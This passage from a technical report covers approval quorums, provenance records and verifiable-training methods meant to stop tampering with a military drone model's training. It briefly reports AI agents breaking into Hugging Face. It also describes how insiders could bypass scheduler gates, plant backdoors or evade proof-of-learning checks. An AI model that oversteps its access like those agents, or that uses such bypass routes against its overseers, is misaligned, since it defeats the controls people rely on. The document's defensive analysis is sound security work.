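None of these products treats a training run as a single object with its own set of approvals. The programme has to write the code for that itself, and should keep it short enough to meet Anderson's third requirement.

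### The promotion gate

The job manifest fixes which checkpoint a run starts from, but somebody must first decide whether that checkpoint may enter the cluster. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate" that checks models, datasets and software packages before they enter a trusted environment for training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate can allow, block or quarantine an item, and it records each decision.

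The evidence consists of signed claims tied to the item's digest. Claims about training cover mostly the same information as the job manifest: data, code, libraries, hyperparameters, hardware, and the run's times and outputs. Claims about release cover the file format, any embedded code, the results of security scans, and the permissions the model needs.

In one example, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint from a public website. Its file format allows hidden code to run when a program loads the weights. The gate quarantines the file and lists what is missing, such as a signature or a safer format. If the organisation also loads the file in an isolated test environment and the file tries to open a network connection, the gate can block the file.

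The drone programme would need a stricter version. A signature in this design shows only who made a claim, so the programme would have to add the two-person quorum. Tan and colleagues also record some hyperparameters only as hashes, which software can compare, but an approver can't see the values to judge them. Claims about a run's end time and output can't be made until the run is over, so the gate can check them only when the weights move to the next stage.

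*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a position paper and reports no results. Its planned tests involve a compromised software package, malicious files from a model-sharing site and models with backdoors. The tests would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that flagged everything would score perfectly, so the planned count of false alarms on clean files matters just as much. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning a file can't reliably detect a subtle backdoor.

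### Restarts

Large training runs rarely finish without interruption. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a 2024 language model, on 16,384 GPUs. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Most came from faults in the GPUs or their memory. After each one, the system restarted the job from its last saved checkpoint.

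If two people had been required to approve every restart, Meta would have needed 838 signatures, many in the middle of the night. If each pair of signatures had taken half an hour to collect, training would have paused for about 210 hours, or 16% of the period. The approvers would probably have started signing without reviewing the requests.

The drone update is much smaller. At the same failure rate per GPU, a five-day run on 64 GPUs would average only 0.15 interruptions. But schedulers also pause jobs to make room for more urgent ones, and a later model may need a larger cluster. It therefore makes sense to approve a bounded run, meaning one set of inputs and settings with a total compute limit and an end date, and to let the job restart automatically within those limits.

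The gate then needs to remember what earlier attempts have used. Let G be the approved number of GPU-hours, uᵢ the number used in attempt i, and g the number of GPUs. The time limit for the next attempt is

T = (G − Σ uᵢ) / g.

Suppose the drone run needs 120 hours on 64 GPUs, or 7,680 GPU-hours, and the approvers have allowed 8,000. The run crashes after 50 hours, having used 3,200 GPU-hours, and its last checkpoint was saved at hour 48. The gate allows the next attempt (8,000 − 3,200) / 64 = 75 hours. The run needs 72 more hours from the checkpoint, so it can still finish. A second crash might use up the margin, and the engineer would then have to ask for an extension.

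A restart also loads a checkpoint the approvers have never seen. The manifest contains the digest of the base checkpoint, but the checkpoint from hour 48 didn't exist when they signed. An attacker could replace it with other weights and then crash the job. To prevent this, a service outside the job can sign each new checkpoint together with the run number and the training step, and the gate can accept only the latest signed checkpoint for that run. Engineers sometimes need to return to an earlier checkpoint because training has gone wrong. Unlike a restart after a crash, this is a judgment about how the run should proceed, so it should require two approvals.

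### Changes during a run

Engineers often want to change a setting during a training run. For instance, lowering the learning rate may fix a sudden rise in the model's error. If the scheduler accepts such a change from one person, the original approval offers little protection, because an engineer could get harmless settings approved and replace them an hour later.

The approvers can agree to foreseeable changes in advance. For example, the manifest might allow the training program to halve the learning rate up to three times if the error rises for 500 steps. For any other change, the engineer would submit an amendment with the digest of the old manifest, the new values and the checkpoint at which they take effect. The run could continue under the old settings until two approvers signed the amendment, or the engineer could pause it if those settings were ruining the model.

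Pausing a run should require fewer people than changing it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about a critical security boundary is false. The drone programme could likewise let one person pause a run, and let the run resume under the same manifest without new signatures. It should notify the other approvers each time, as with an emergency override.

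Someone can also change a run from inside, because Kubernetes lets users with the right permission open a command line in a running container and edit files or start another program. A webhook can refuse these connections for any run that might lead to a release. Engineers would then have to diagnose problems from logs and measurements, which is less convenient.

### Interactive sessions and small jobs

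In an interactive session, an engineer reserves a GPU and types commands as she goes. The gate can check the container image and the time limit, but nobody can approve commands she hasn't written yet. Recording the session helps investigators later but doesn't prevent an unapproved run. The simplest answer is to allow interactive sessions only on the separate research cluster, whose weights can never go to the fleet.

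Requiring two people to approve any training run above 100 GPU-hours would help protect the budget, since large runs cost the most, but a run's size is a poor guide to how much harm it can do to a model. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in a language model by fine-tuning it on as few as 1,000 clean examples mixed with poisoned ones. A job of that size could take less than an hour and fall below the approval threshold.

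An engineer can also split a large job into jobs small enough to be exempt. With a 100-hour exemption, the drone run of 7,680 GPU-hours could go through as about 80 jobs, each continuing from the last one's checkpoint. Regulators face a similar problem with customers who spread their work over several cloud providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which each provider adds up a customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at fractions of the legal threshold. A single cluster can do better by storing a running total with each checkpoint and adding each new job's hours to it.

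A more useful rule depends on where the weights may go:

| Job | Approvals before it starts | Permitted use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive session or small experiment | None | Research cluster only |
| Large experiment | One colleague | Research cluster only |
| Training of a model for release | Two of five approvers | May go to the release gate |
| A model that labels or generates data for such a run | Two of five approvers | Its output may go to the data approvers |

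The last row closes a loophole in which an engineer could train a model on the research cluster without approval and then use it to label the winter footage. The model's mistakes would reach a drone through the labels, even though the model itself never would. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports a related recommendation from OpenAI that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including data generation and grading, so that they can undo the effects.

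### How much approvals slow research

As with code review, the main objection to quorums is that researchers try many things quickly and can't wait for signatures each time. This objection is reasonable if the rule covers every run. Suppose a team starts 40 runs a week and each of two approvers needs 20 minutes to read a manifest. Together, the approvers would spend almost 27 hours a week reading manifests. If only two of the 40 runs train a model for release, the tiered rule cuts this to 80 minutes, plus a little time for colleagues to look at the large experiments.

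Describing a release run as an experiment gains little, because the release gate won't accept the weights. The drawback is that a model trained as an experiment has to be trained again before release, which takes up to 8,000 GPU-hours for the drone model. Retraining a model the size of Llama 3 405B could take months, so a company training one would have to get approval before its main run. It could still run small experiments without approval.

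OpenAI's recent experience shows that safety controls can slow research and add to its costs, although it doesn't show how much approvals alone would add. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened security in its research environments. This caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, according to Help Net Security, and monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it covered. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Most of the measures it describes involve isolation, monitoring and testing, which probably take far more work than two signatures. Reading the manifest properly is the harder part of an approval, and a tiered rule leaves people time to do it.

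### Processes outside the scheduler

These checks assume that jobs go through the scheduler, but a cluster administrator can often start jobs without it. In Kubernetes, the program that manages each node also starts any job described in a certain local folder, without waiting for permission from the API server. An administrator who can write to that folder can therefore run unapproved training on that node. On a Slurm cluster, someone with full control of a node can log in and start a program by hand.

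Administrators can also switch off the gate. Kubernetes exempts the webhook's own registration from webhook checks, so that a faulty webhook can't lock everyone out of the cluster. Anyone with permission to edit the registration can therefore delete it without anyone else's approval. The drone programme should remove that permission from everyday accounts and protect it as strictly as the policy file.

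Other machines can also limit what an unapproved process can do. The data store can release shards only to nodes running an approved job, and nodes can refuse to exchange updates with machines outside their run. An administrator might still train a small model on one node's eight GPUs with her own data, but she couldn't use the other 56.

Agora trains language models over the internet, where membership is much harder to manage. Avraham and colleagues used it to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, alongside a few of their own. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. A single gatekeeper, the Authorizer, checks each machine's software package, admits the machine and assigns it to one part of the model. The machines then find one another through a shared directory and exchange data directly.

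The drone programme could combine a gatekeeper with credentials that the machines check for themselves:

1. Each node creates a key pair and gives the public key to the gatekeeper.
2. The gatekeeper checks the node and the signed job manifest, then signs a credential that contains the node's public key, the run number and an expiry time.
3. When two nodes connect, each sends its credential and proves that it holds the matching private key.
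4. Each node verifies the other's credential with the gatekeeper's public key. If the run numbers differ or the credential has expired, it closes the connection.

The third step stops an attacker from using a copied credential. Since the nodes already have the gatekeeper's public key, they can reject a node that the gatekeeper never admitted, even if the gatekeeper is offline. But notice of an expulsion doesn't reach them immediately. If credentials last an hour, an expelled node may stay connected for up to an hour.

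An attacker who stole the gatekeeper's key could sign credentials for any machine, so each node should also check the approvers' signatures on the manifest, which the gatekeeper can't forge. The attacker could then add a machine to an approved run but couldn't start an unapproved one. That machine could still send bad updates, so the manifest might also list which nodes may take part.

Agora also shows the limits of guarding one cluster. If volunteers can train a model of this size on home computers, an insider who copies the drone footage can train on it elsewhere. The scheduler can't prevent that, so the programme would have to rely on the release gate to keep the resulting weights off the aircraft.

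A monitoring program can easily spot some unapproved activity by comparing the list of scheduled jobs with the GPUs that are drawing power. It can raise an alarm if a busy GPU has no job. The program should run on separate equipment under a different administrator. Distinguishing training from other work is harder. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their jobs.

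### OpenAI's safety cases and Control Room

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a rule that resembles a quorum for training runs. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks, similar to documents used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this standard an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI developers will find it hard to match the rigour of those industries.

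Several senior leaders would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家 lists a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. With those three roles, all three people would effectively have to approve each run, so a company would need deputies to cover absences. The research leader would also approve work from their own department. OpenAI would hold the run's leaders accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to read it carefully.

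thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power doesn't all sit at one level of management. This is a good suggestion for much the same reason that approvers should use different equipment. Three executives with the same launch date in mind may make the same mistake.

The proposal includes one automatic control, which should pause a run already under way if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it in time. The review by senior leaders, as IT之家 describes it, is a management procedure, and the article does not mention a scheduler that checks their signatures. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

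OpenAI came closer to a gate in November, when it announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping jobs across its research clusters. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system covers every research workload that generates output from a model. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains how it works. Each job includes an identification number whenever it requests output from a model. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Jobs in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. If Control Room stops working, the engine denies all requests.

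Control Room can cut off a job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The delay exists because the engines briefly store recent answers instead of checking again for every request. An expiry time on a node's credential involves the same compromise, but with a much longer wait. OpenAI also continually checks for models started outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

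The link between the job and the safety case is the important detail for a quorum gate, and Raj doesn't mention signatures or digests. If the system requires only a link, an engineer could attach a different job to a safety case that the leaders had already approved. A signed manifest would prevent this by tying the approval to exact code, data and settings.

Control Room also acts on a model's output, not on the training computation. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a stopped job's process may keep running, although it gets nothing more from the model. That is enough to stop reinforcement learning, which needs a constant supply of new attempts from the model. But the drone's vision model learns from recorded footage, so the same design wouldn't stop its training. The programme could instead have the data store deny further shards to a stopped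 job. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used Control Room or how many false alarms have led to intervention.

### Chips that require permission

An administrator with full control of a machine can bypass most software restrictions on it, so some researchers want the chip itself to check for permission. Sastry, Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that AI chips could require the consent of several parties before a risky training run. Belfield proposes extending control of chips to relations between states. According to Ansari's summary, the plan includes an international AI agency and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

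Petrie has described a possible design for such a chip, with thousands of small security blocks scattered across it, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs. Each block holds an allowance that falls as the chip computes. To renew it, the block generates a random number and waits for a licence signed with the right key. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100.

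This design could support a quorum without much change to the chip. Several parties could use a threshold signature scheme to jointly produce the one signature that each block checks. The scheme would still hide who signed, so the parties would need to keep a separate record of that.

This kind of licence limits only how much a chip computes, so an engineer with a valid licence for the drone run could use it to train on a different dataset. Petrie and colleagues' second design, FlexHEG, might address this by putting a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. The processor monitors all instructions and data going in and out, and could in principle compare them with a signed manifest. Ansari points out that the enclosure creates a single point of failure and that no published work has measured how much the monitoring would slow the chip.

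These designs are a long way from use. Ansari rates proposed mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". On-chip metering, which both of Petrie's designs use, is rated "requires R&D", one step above the bottom, meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Enforcement built into hardware is also among the least mature mechanisms in the survey. A chip that enforced a quorum would need both a reliable licence check and a way for several parties to control it, so it is unlikely to arrive sooner. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years for development, and that the chips would then take four years to spread widely enough.

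The H100 already has counters, accessible through its firmware, that track its operations, memory use and power consumption. They are meant for finding faults, so a skilled administrator might be able to falsify them. The drone programme could still compare the counters with the scheduler's record of GPU-hours, since a large difference would suggest that someone had run an extra job.

If permission chips arrive, a manufacturer or foreign government whose signature was necessary for every licence could stop an armed force's training by refusing to sign. The force would probably insist on holding all the signing keys itself. The chips would then protect it against its own administrators but give other countries no say over what it trained.

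## Proving that the weights came from the approved run

When the drone run ends, the programme has a file of weights and a manifest that two approvers signed. Nothing in the file, which is just a long list of numbers, connects it to the manifest. Another model with the same architecture would fill a file of the same size and format, so a storage administrator could replace the file with a model she trained elsewhere, and the approvers might not notice.

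Testing the model won't reliably expose the swap. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted ten errors of their choice in Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, by interfering with its training. All ten appeared in the finished model, yet the share of tokens (word fragments) it predicted correctly rose by 0.024 percentage points.

### The provenance record

The training service can close this gap by signing a provenance record when the run ends. Let d(w) be the digest of the weights, d(M) the digest of the job manifest, r the run number and K the service's private key. The record is

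A = Sign(K; d(w), d(M), r, start time, end time).

The release gate accepts a file f only if

A has a valid signature, H(f) = d(w), and M has at least two valid approvals.

The manifest already contains the digests of the code, the data and the base checkpoint, so the record ties the weights to all of them. If the administrator swaps the file, H(f) no longer matches the record. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes the same attack on ordinary software, in which someone alters a properly built package and uploads it again with its original record.

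Deciding whether to believe the record is harder, because the signature shows only that someone with the service's key signed it. The programme could trust the service, use hardware that attests to the software it is running, repeat parts of the training, or require a mathematical proof.

### Training as a software build

SLSA's build track sets the requirements for a believable build record. Level 1 requires only that a record exist, and forging it is trivial. At Level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 adds protection against tampering during the build.

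A training run fits SLSA's vocabulary fairly well:

| SLSA's term | In the drone update |
|---|---|
| Tenant, the untrusted user who defines the build | The engineer who submits the run |
| Control plane, which starts the build and produces the record | The scheduler and its gate |
| External parameters | Hyperparameters and limits |
| Dependencies | Code, libraries, dataset and base checkpoint |
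| Output | The finished weights |

The most useful Level 3 rule keeps the signing key away from the steps the tenant controls, because a training script that could read the key could sign a record for any file. Level 3 also forbids one build from influencing another, which matters on a cluster where many engineers share machines.

The analogy is weaker for inputs. At Level 3, SLSA requires a complete list of external parameters but only a best effort at listing dependencies. That may be tolerable for a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its source code, but a model's dataset and base checkpoint are dependencies, and omitting one could hide the whole attack. Level 3 also lets a build use the network, so a training script could download an extra shard during a run. The drone programme should require a complete list of dependencies and block network access to anything outside the manifest.

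SLSA also lets the tenant's own process report the output's digest. It argues that this is harmless because a malicious build that falsely claims to have produced a good package will still have the wrong source in its record. That argument doesn't cover the reverse case, where someone tampers with a machine during an approved run and reports the digest of a bad file. The control plane should therefore compute the digest itself, from the files in a folder that only the run can write to. Even then, an approved script could copy a finished model from its inputs to its outputs, so code reviewers have to confirm that the script trains the model it outputs.

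Level 3 also requires a fresh environment for every build, but a restarted training job has to load a checkpoint from the previous attempt. The record could treat all the attempts as one build and list every signed checkpoint the job resumed from.

Finally, a truthful record can describe a bad build. *provenance theatre signed is not safe* (2026), a post on a minor security blog, reports that malicious packages from the TanStack software project carried valid SLSA records in May 2026, and that the project's own release process had built them from its main branch. If this is right, a gate that checked only for a valid record from the expected source would have accepted the packages.

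### A trusted training service

AIBoMGen is a working example of a service that trains models and vouches for the result. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe it as a neutral observer that doesn't depend on the model's developer to report honestly. A job goes through four steps:

1. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and the training settings. She can't upload code or open a command line.
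2. A worker runs a fixed training procedure in an isolated container and records the settings and the software environment.
3. The worker computes SHA-256 digests of the inputs and outputs and signs them in an in-toto record.
4. It produces a signed bill of materials, a standardised list of everything that went into the model, which refers to the in-toto record.

Producing the bill of materials took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, on a single machine with an NVIDIA RTX 3060, a consumer GPU. This added 3% to a 13-second training job but less than 0.2% to one that took almost four minutes. These jobs were small. Computing the digest of ten terabytes of footage would take minutes, which is still negligible compared with a five-day run.

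The service's main drawback is inflexibility. It supports only classification and regression on images and tables, using the TensorFlow software library and procedures that its operators have vetted. A drone model that sorts images of vehicles might qualify, but the engineers' revised training code would not run. The programme could build a similar service that runs any script approved in two-person review. The script would need strict isolation from the signing key.

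Vandendriessche and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept that isn't ready for production. It signs everything with one key, and they suggest moving such keys to a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it. An HSM stops an administrator from copying the key, but it will still sign a false record if she changes the software that sends it requests. SLSA advises users to reject a platform's records unless they trust its controls over administrators, such as two-person approval. In the drone programme, changing the training service should require approval from at least as many people as releasing a model does.

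### Attestation by the hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces the need to trust administrators. It is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operator's software, and it can attest to the code it is running.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system built at Intel Labs that runs training inside a TEE. Before the job starts, the system checks the environment and the digests of the inputs. When the job ends, it signs a record of the inputs, outputs and environment with a key that the TEE generated. Each record also contains the digests of its inputs' records, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its data. The system stores the records in a public, append-only log.

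Spoczynski and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, and two versions of a model that ranks search results, each built on a language model of about 2 billion weights. Training slowed by less than 8% in every test, and record-keeping caused most of the slowdown. They describe these measurements as preliminary and don't give a detailed breakdown. They also cite a separate study in which running the fine-tuning of models such as Llama 2 inside Intel's TEEs added less than 10% overhead.

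The prototype used Intel TDX, which protects a virtual machine on the main processor. Most large-scale training happens on GPUs, and Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that poor support for attesting GPUs was an obstacle. The problem apparently remained in June 2026, when *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, listed trusted execution on the GPUs within a machine as an open problem for its design. Before the drone programme relies on attestation for a 64-GPU run, it should ask its supplier to demonstrate that the attestation covers every GPU and the links between them.

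Atlas also excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks of secrets through, for example, timing or power use). A cloud customer may accept that, but an armed force worried about insiders has less reason to, because some of those insiders have physical access to the machines.

AICert, a tool from Mithril Security, relies on a simpler security chip that records which software a machine loaded at start-up. AICert links this record to the training settings, the dataset's digests and the finished weights. Vandendriessche and colleagues point out that this approach gives only a coarse view of what happens after start-up.

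### Why the same run gives different weights

The most direct check is to repeat the run and compare the results. If a second cluster with different administrators produces weights with the same digest, an attacker could have altered the weights only by tampering with both clusters in the same way. This applies the in-toto threshold of two to training.

Unfortunately, two honest runs usually give slightly different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose that a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

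(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

A GPU splits a long sum among many small processing units, and the order in which it combines their results can vary with the GPU model and the timing. If the order differs between two runs of the same training job, their results differ slightly at first, and the differences grow because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. The two runs then end with weight files that have different digests.

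Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The slowdown is much larger when engineers split individual layers across GPUs, as they often do with very large models, because the available settings for a fixed order then cut the speed of communication between GPUs by 64% to 89%.

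An exact repeat may well be practical for the drone model. The programme could run identical GPUs and software on both clusters, fix the order of operations and use another 7,680 GPU-hours. A mismatch would be a good reason to hold the release until engineers had found the first checkpoint at which the two runs differed. It wouldn't prove sabotage, because faulty chips occasionally produce wrong numbers without reporting an error.

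### Repeating samples of the run

Repeating the whole run doubles the cost, which is much harder to justify for a large language model. Proof-of-learning, an earlier method, therefore repeats only parts of the run. The trainer saves intermediate weights and a list of the data used at each step. A verifier starts from one saved copy, repeats the next few steps and checks whether the result is close enough to the next saved copy.

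An attacker can exploit the allowance for weights that are only "close enough". Su and colleagues tested a version of proof-of-learning that measures a single overall distance between the two sets of weights, against an attacker who makes the largest change that will still pass. With Qwen3-4B, no attack succeeded when the verifier checked every step separately, but all of them did when it checked 2,000 steps at a time. With ResNet-152, an image model and so closer to the drone's, 60% succeeded even when the verifier checked every step. Su and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own and didn't reproduce the whole original system, but the weakness makes sense, because a small change aimed at one behaviour can keep the overall distance within the limit.

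Their own design, OVIG, compares gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to reduce the model's error. It is meant for a customer who pays an outside provider to train a model:

1. The customer publishes the base model, the data, the settings, the random seeds and the tolerance for differences.
2. The provider trains the model, saves the weights at regular intervals and publishes a Merkle root that commits it to those copies.
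3. Only then does a random draw select the intervals to check, so the provider can't prepare for it.
4. Each member of a committee repeats the selected intervals. The member computes one set of gradients from the repeated weights and another from the provider's, and compares the differences with the tolerance.
5. The committee decides by majority. If an interval fails, the provider loses its payment and a deposit.

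Su and colleagues set the tolerance by measuring the differences between honest runs on ten kinds of GPU, then tripled it for the attack tests. With the original tolerance, at most 0.43% of honest steps failed in their main tests. OVIG detected every attack in the intervals they checked, including one in which the provider skipped a tenth of each batch. Most of the Qwen3-4B tests trained only about 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights, although one test of honest runs trained about a billion.

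Checking 5% of the intervals with a committee of five added 14.3% to the computing time. This figure comes from modelling a run of a million steps on the basis of measured costs. With 2,000 steps per interval, that run has 500 intervals, of which the committee checks 25. If an attacker tampers with a of them, the chance that the committee checks at least one is

1 − C(500 − a, 25) / C(500, 25).

The committee has a 5% chance of catching tampering in one interval and about a 40% chance if the tampering spans ten. Su and colleagues planted ten errors in one experiment, interfering with only 100 steps for each. If those steps are consecutive, they can fit inside a single interval, and the committee will probably miss the error.

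OVIG deals with this through the deposit. In the modelled run, about $493 would be enough to make cheating unprofitable for a provider that cares only about money. A foreign intelligence service would accept losing $493 for a 95% chance of sabotaging a drone fleet, so the calculation is of little use to an armed force. The drone programme should check every interval, which costs about as much as a full repeat but works across different kinds of GPU. The committee also has to see the training data, so its members would need clearance for the footage.

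### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. Such a proof could show that a particular base model, dataset and training procedure produce particular weights, even if the verifier never sees the data.

These proofs are still very slow to produce. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the VeriLoRA system needs about 250 seconds to prove one training step for a language model with 13 billion weights. That step uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. At that rate, a proof of 10,000 steps would take 29 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for a similar kind of fine-tuning, depending on the size of the add-on. Checking is much easier. A laptop verified the final proof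 for the whole run in less than a fifth of a second.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates proving times for models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. It timed each kind of operation separately on an NVIDIA A100 GPU with artificial data and added up the results for each model size, so the 13-billion-weight figure does not come from proving an actual training run.

Existing systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performs. Their proofs require exact arithmetic, so they convert the model to fixed-point numbers, whose rounding differs from the GPU's. A proof about the converted model therefore doesn't strictly establish how the real weights were produced.

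Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove the GPU's own arithmetic. The trainer would commit to the data, starting weights and procedure in advance, then publish digests of intermediate results during training. Devices controlled by an auditor would record the traffic between machines, so the trainer couldn't invent a run. The auditor would then pick random steps, and the trainer would repeat them and prove that the results match.

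They forecast a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million on a budget of $100 million. They describe the target values as "not yet measured" and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust the weights, for a model with at least a million weights. They write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof, apparently meaning for the GPU's own arithmetic, since they also cite fixed-point systems that have handled larger models. If it is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The first version would also leave out reinforcement learning and training across several data centres.

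The proposal relies on sampling too. The auditor checks 4,605 randomly chosen numbers from each result it challenges, which almost certainly reveals an error that affects 1% of the result's numbers. If an attacker changed only 0.01% of them, the chance of detection would be 1 − 0.9999⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 37%.

The main advantage of zero-knowledge proofs is secrecy, but the drone programme needs little of it internally because its approvers can look at the footage and the code. The proofs would be more valuable between a government and a contractor that won't reveal its methods, or between two states that have agreed to limit their training runs.

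| Reason to believe the record | What it shows | Cost | Largest model tested | What the programme still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted service (AIBoMGen) | The service recorded these inputs and this output | About 0.4 seconds per job | Not stated; the tests ran on one consumer GPU | The service's administrators, software and key |
| Hardware attestation (Atlas) | Known software handled these inputs and this output in a protected environment | Under 8%, in preliminary tests | About 2 billion weights, fine-tuned | The chip maker, physical security, and the GPUs |
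| Repeating samples (OVIG) | The checked intervals match the procedure, within a tolerance | 14.3% when checking 5% of intervals | About 4 billion weights, most of them frozen | The committee's majority, the tolerance, and the unchecked intervals |
| Zero-knowledge proof (VeriLoRA) | The arithmetic of one fine-tuning step is correct, in fixed-point form | About 250 seconds per step | 13 billion weights, for one step | The cryptography, the proof software, and the conversion to fixed-point |

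For the drone update, the best combination is probably a trusted service that can be changed only with two people's approval, plus a full repeat of the training run on a second cluster. The service produces a record for every run with almost no overhead. The repeat protects against a corrupt administrator of the first cluster, but it is worth doing only for models that may go to the fleet.

### What the release approvers can check

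Before three approvers sign for the new drone model, each can run the following checks on their own device:

1. The digest of the file matches the one in the provenance record, and the record has a valid signature from the training service.
2. The record refers to a manifest that two approvers signed, and no other release has used the same run number.
3. The restarts and amendments in the record form an unbroken series from the base checkpoint to the finished weights, and the total computing time is within the approved limit.
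4. The second cluster obtained the same digest, or differences within the agreed tolerance.

The first check may fail even if nobody has tampered with the weights, because engineers often compress a model after training to fit it on a small onboard computer, and this changes every digest. The compression should therefore run as a separate job with its own manifest and record, and its input should be the exact file the training run produced. The approvers can then trace the compressed file back to the original through linked records, similar to those in Atlas.

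The approvers' software also needs a list of trusted training services and expected digests. The list belongs in the policy file, so that changing it requires approval from the same quorum. SLSA likewise recommends two-party review for any change to such a list.

Records can't cover training done before the programme started keeping them. The drone update continues training from the current model, and if engineers trained that model before the service existed, the chain of records ends at a file of unknown origin. A backdoor in that file could survive into the new model even if all four checks pass. The programme could train a replacement from scratch on approved data, which would give later updates a complete history. If that costs too much, the approvers should sign a statement that they accept the old checkpoint without proof of its origin, so that nobody later mistakes their approval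 for that proof.

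## Encrypted weights that need several people to release

The release gate can keep an unapproved model off the drones, but it can't stop a storage administrator from copying the approved one. Signatures and digests reveal changes to a file, but copying a file doesn't change it. Encryption makes the copy useless to anyone without the key. If it takes several people to use the key, even someone with full control of the storage can't read the weights alone.

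### A key for the file and a key for the key

The usual arrangement is envelope encryption. A data key, typically a random 256-bit number, encrypts the large file of weights, and a second key encrypts, or "wraps", the data key. The quorum controls only the second key.

In the drone programme, this could work as follows:

1. When the run ends, the training service generates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it.
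2. The service wraps the data key with the approvers' public key and erases the unwrapped copy. It can lock the weights in this way but can't unlock them again.
3. The storage system keeps the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key side by side.
4. When three approvers agree, they unwrap the data key for one machine, which decrypts the weights and checks their digest against the provenance record.

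The approvers therefore handle 32 bytes, however large the model is. If the programme replaces the approvers' key, it only has to rewrap those 32 bytes. Each model should have its own data key, so that approval to decrypt one model doesn't unlock the others.

Rewrapping doesn't help if somebody has already copied the data key. The programme then has to encrypt the weights again under a new key, and the thief can still read any copy encrypted under the old one.

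### Splitting a key into shares

In 1979, Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key among several people. Its simplest form uses a straight line, which takes two points to determine.

Suppose that the key is 7 and that any two of three officers should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and works modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11:

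f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 → 2, f(3) = 16 → 5

The officers receive the shares (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5). Any two of them can find the line and follow it back to x = 0, where its height is the key:

| Shares | Slope | Key |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) and (2, 2) | 2 − 10 = −8 → 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| (2, 2) and (3, 5) | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 → 7 |
| (1, 10) and (3, 5) | (5 − 10) / 2 → 6 / 2 = 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

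An officer with only one share learns nothing about the key. The point (1, 10) fits a key of 0 with a slope of 10, a key of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possible keys. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, the share gives the officer no reason to favor any of them.

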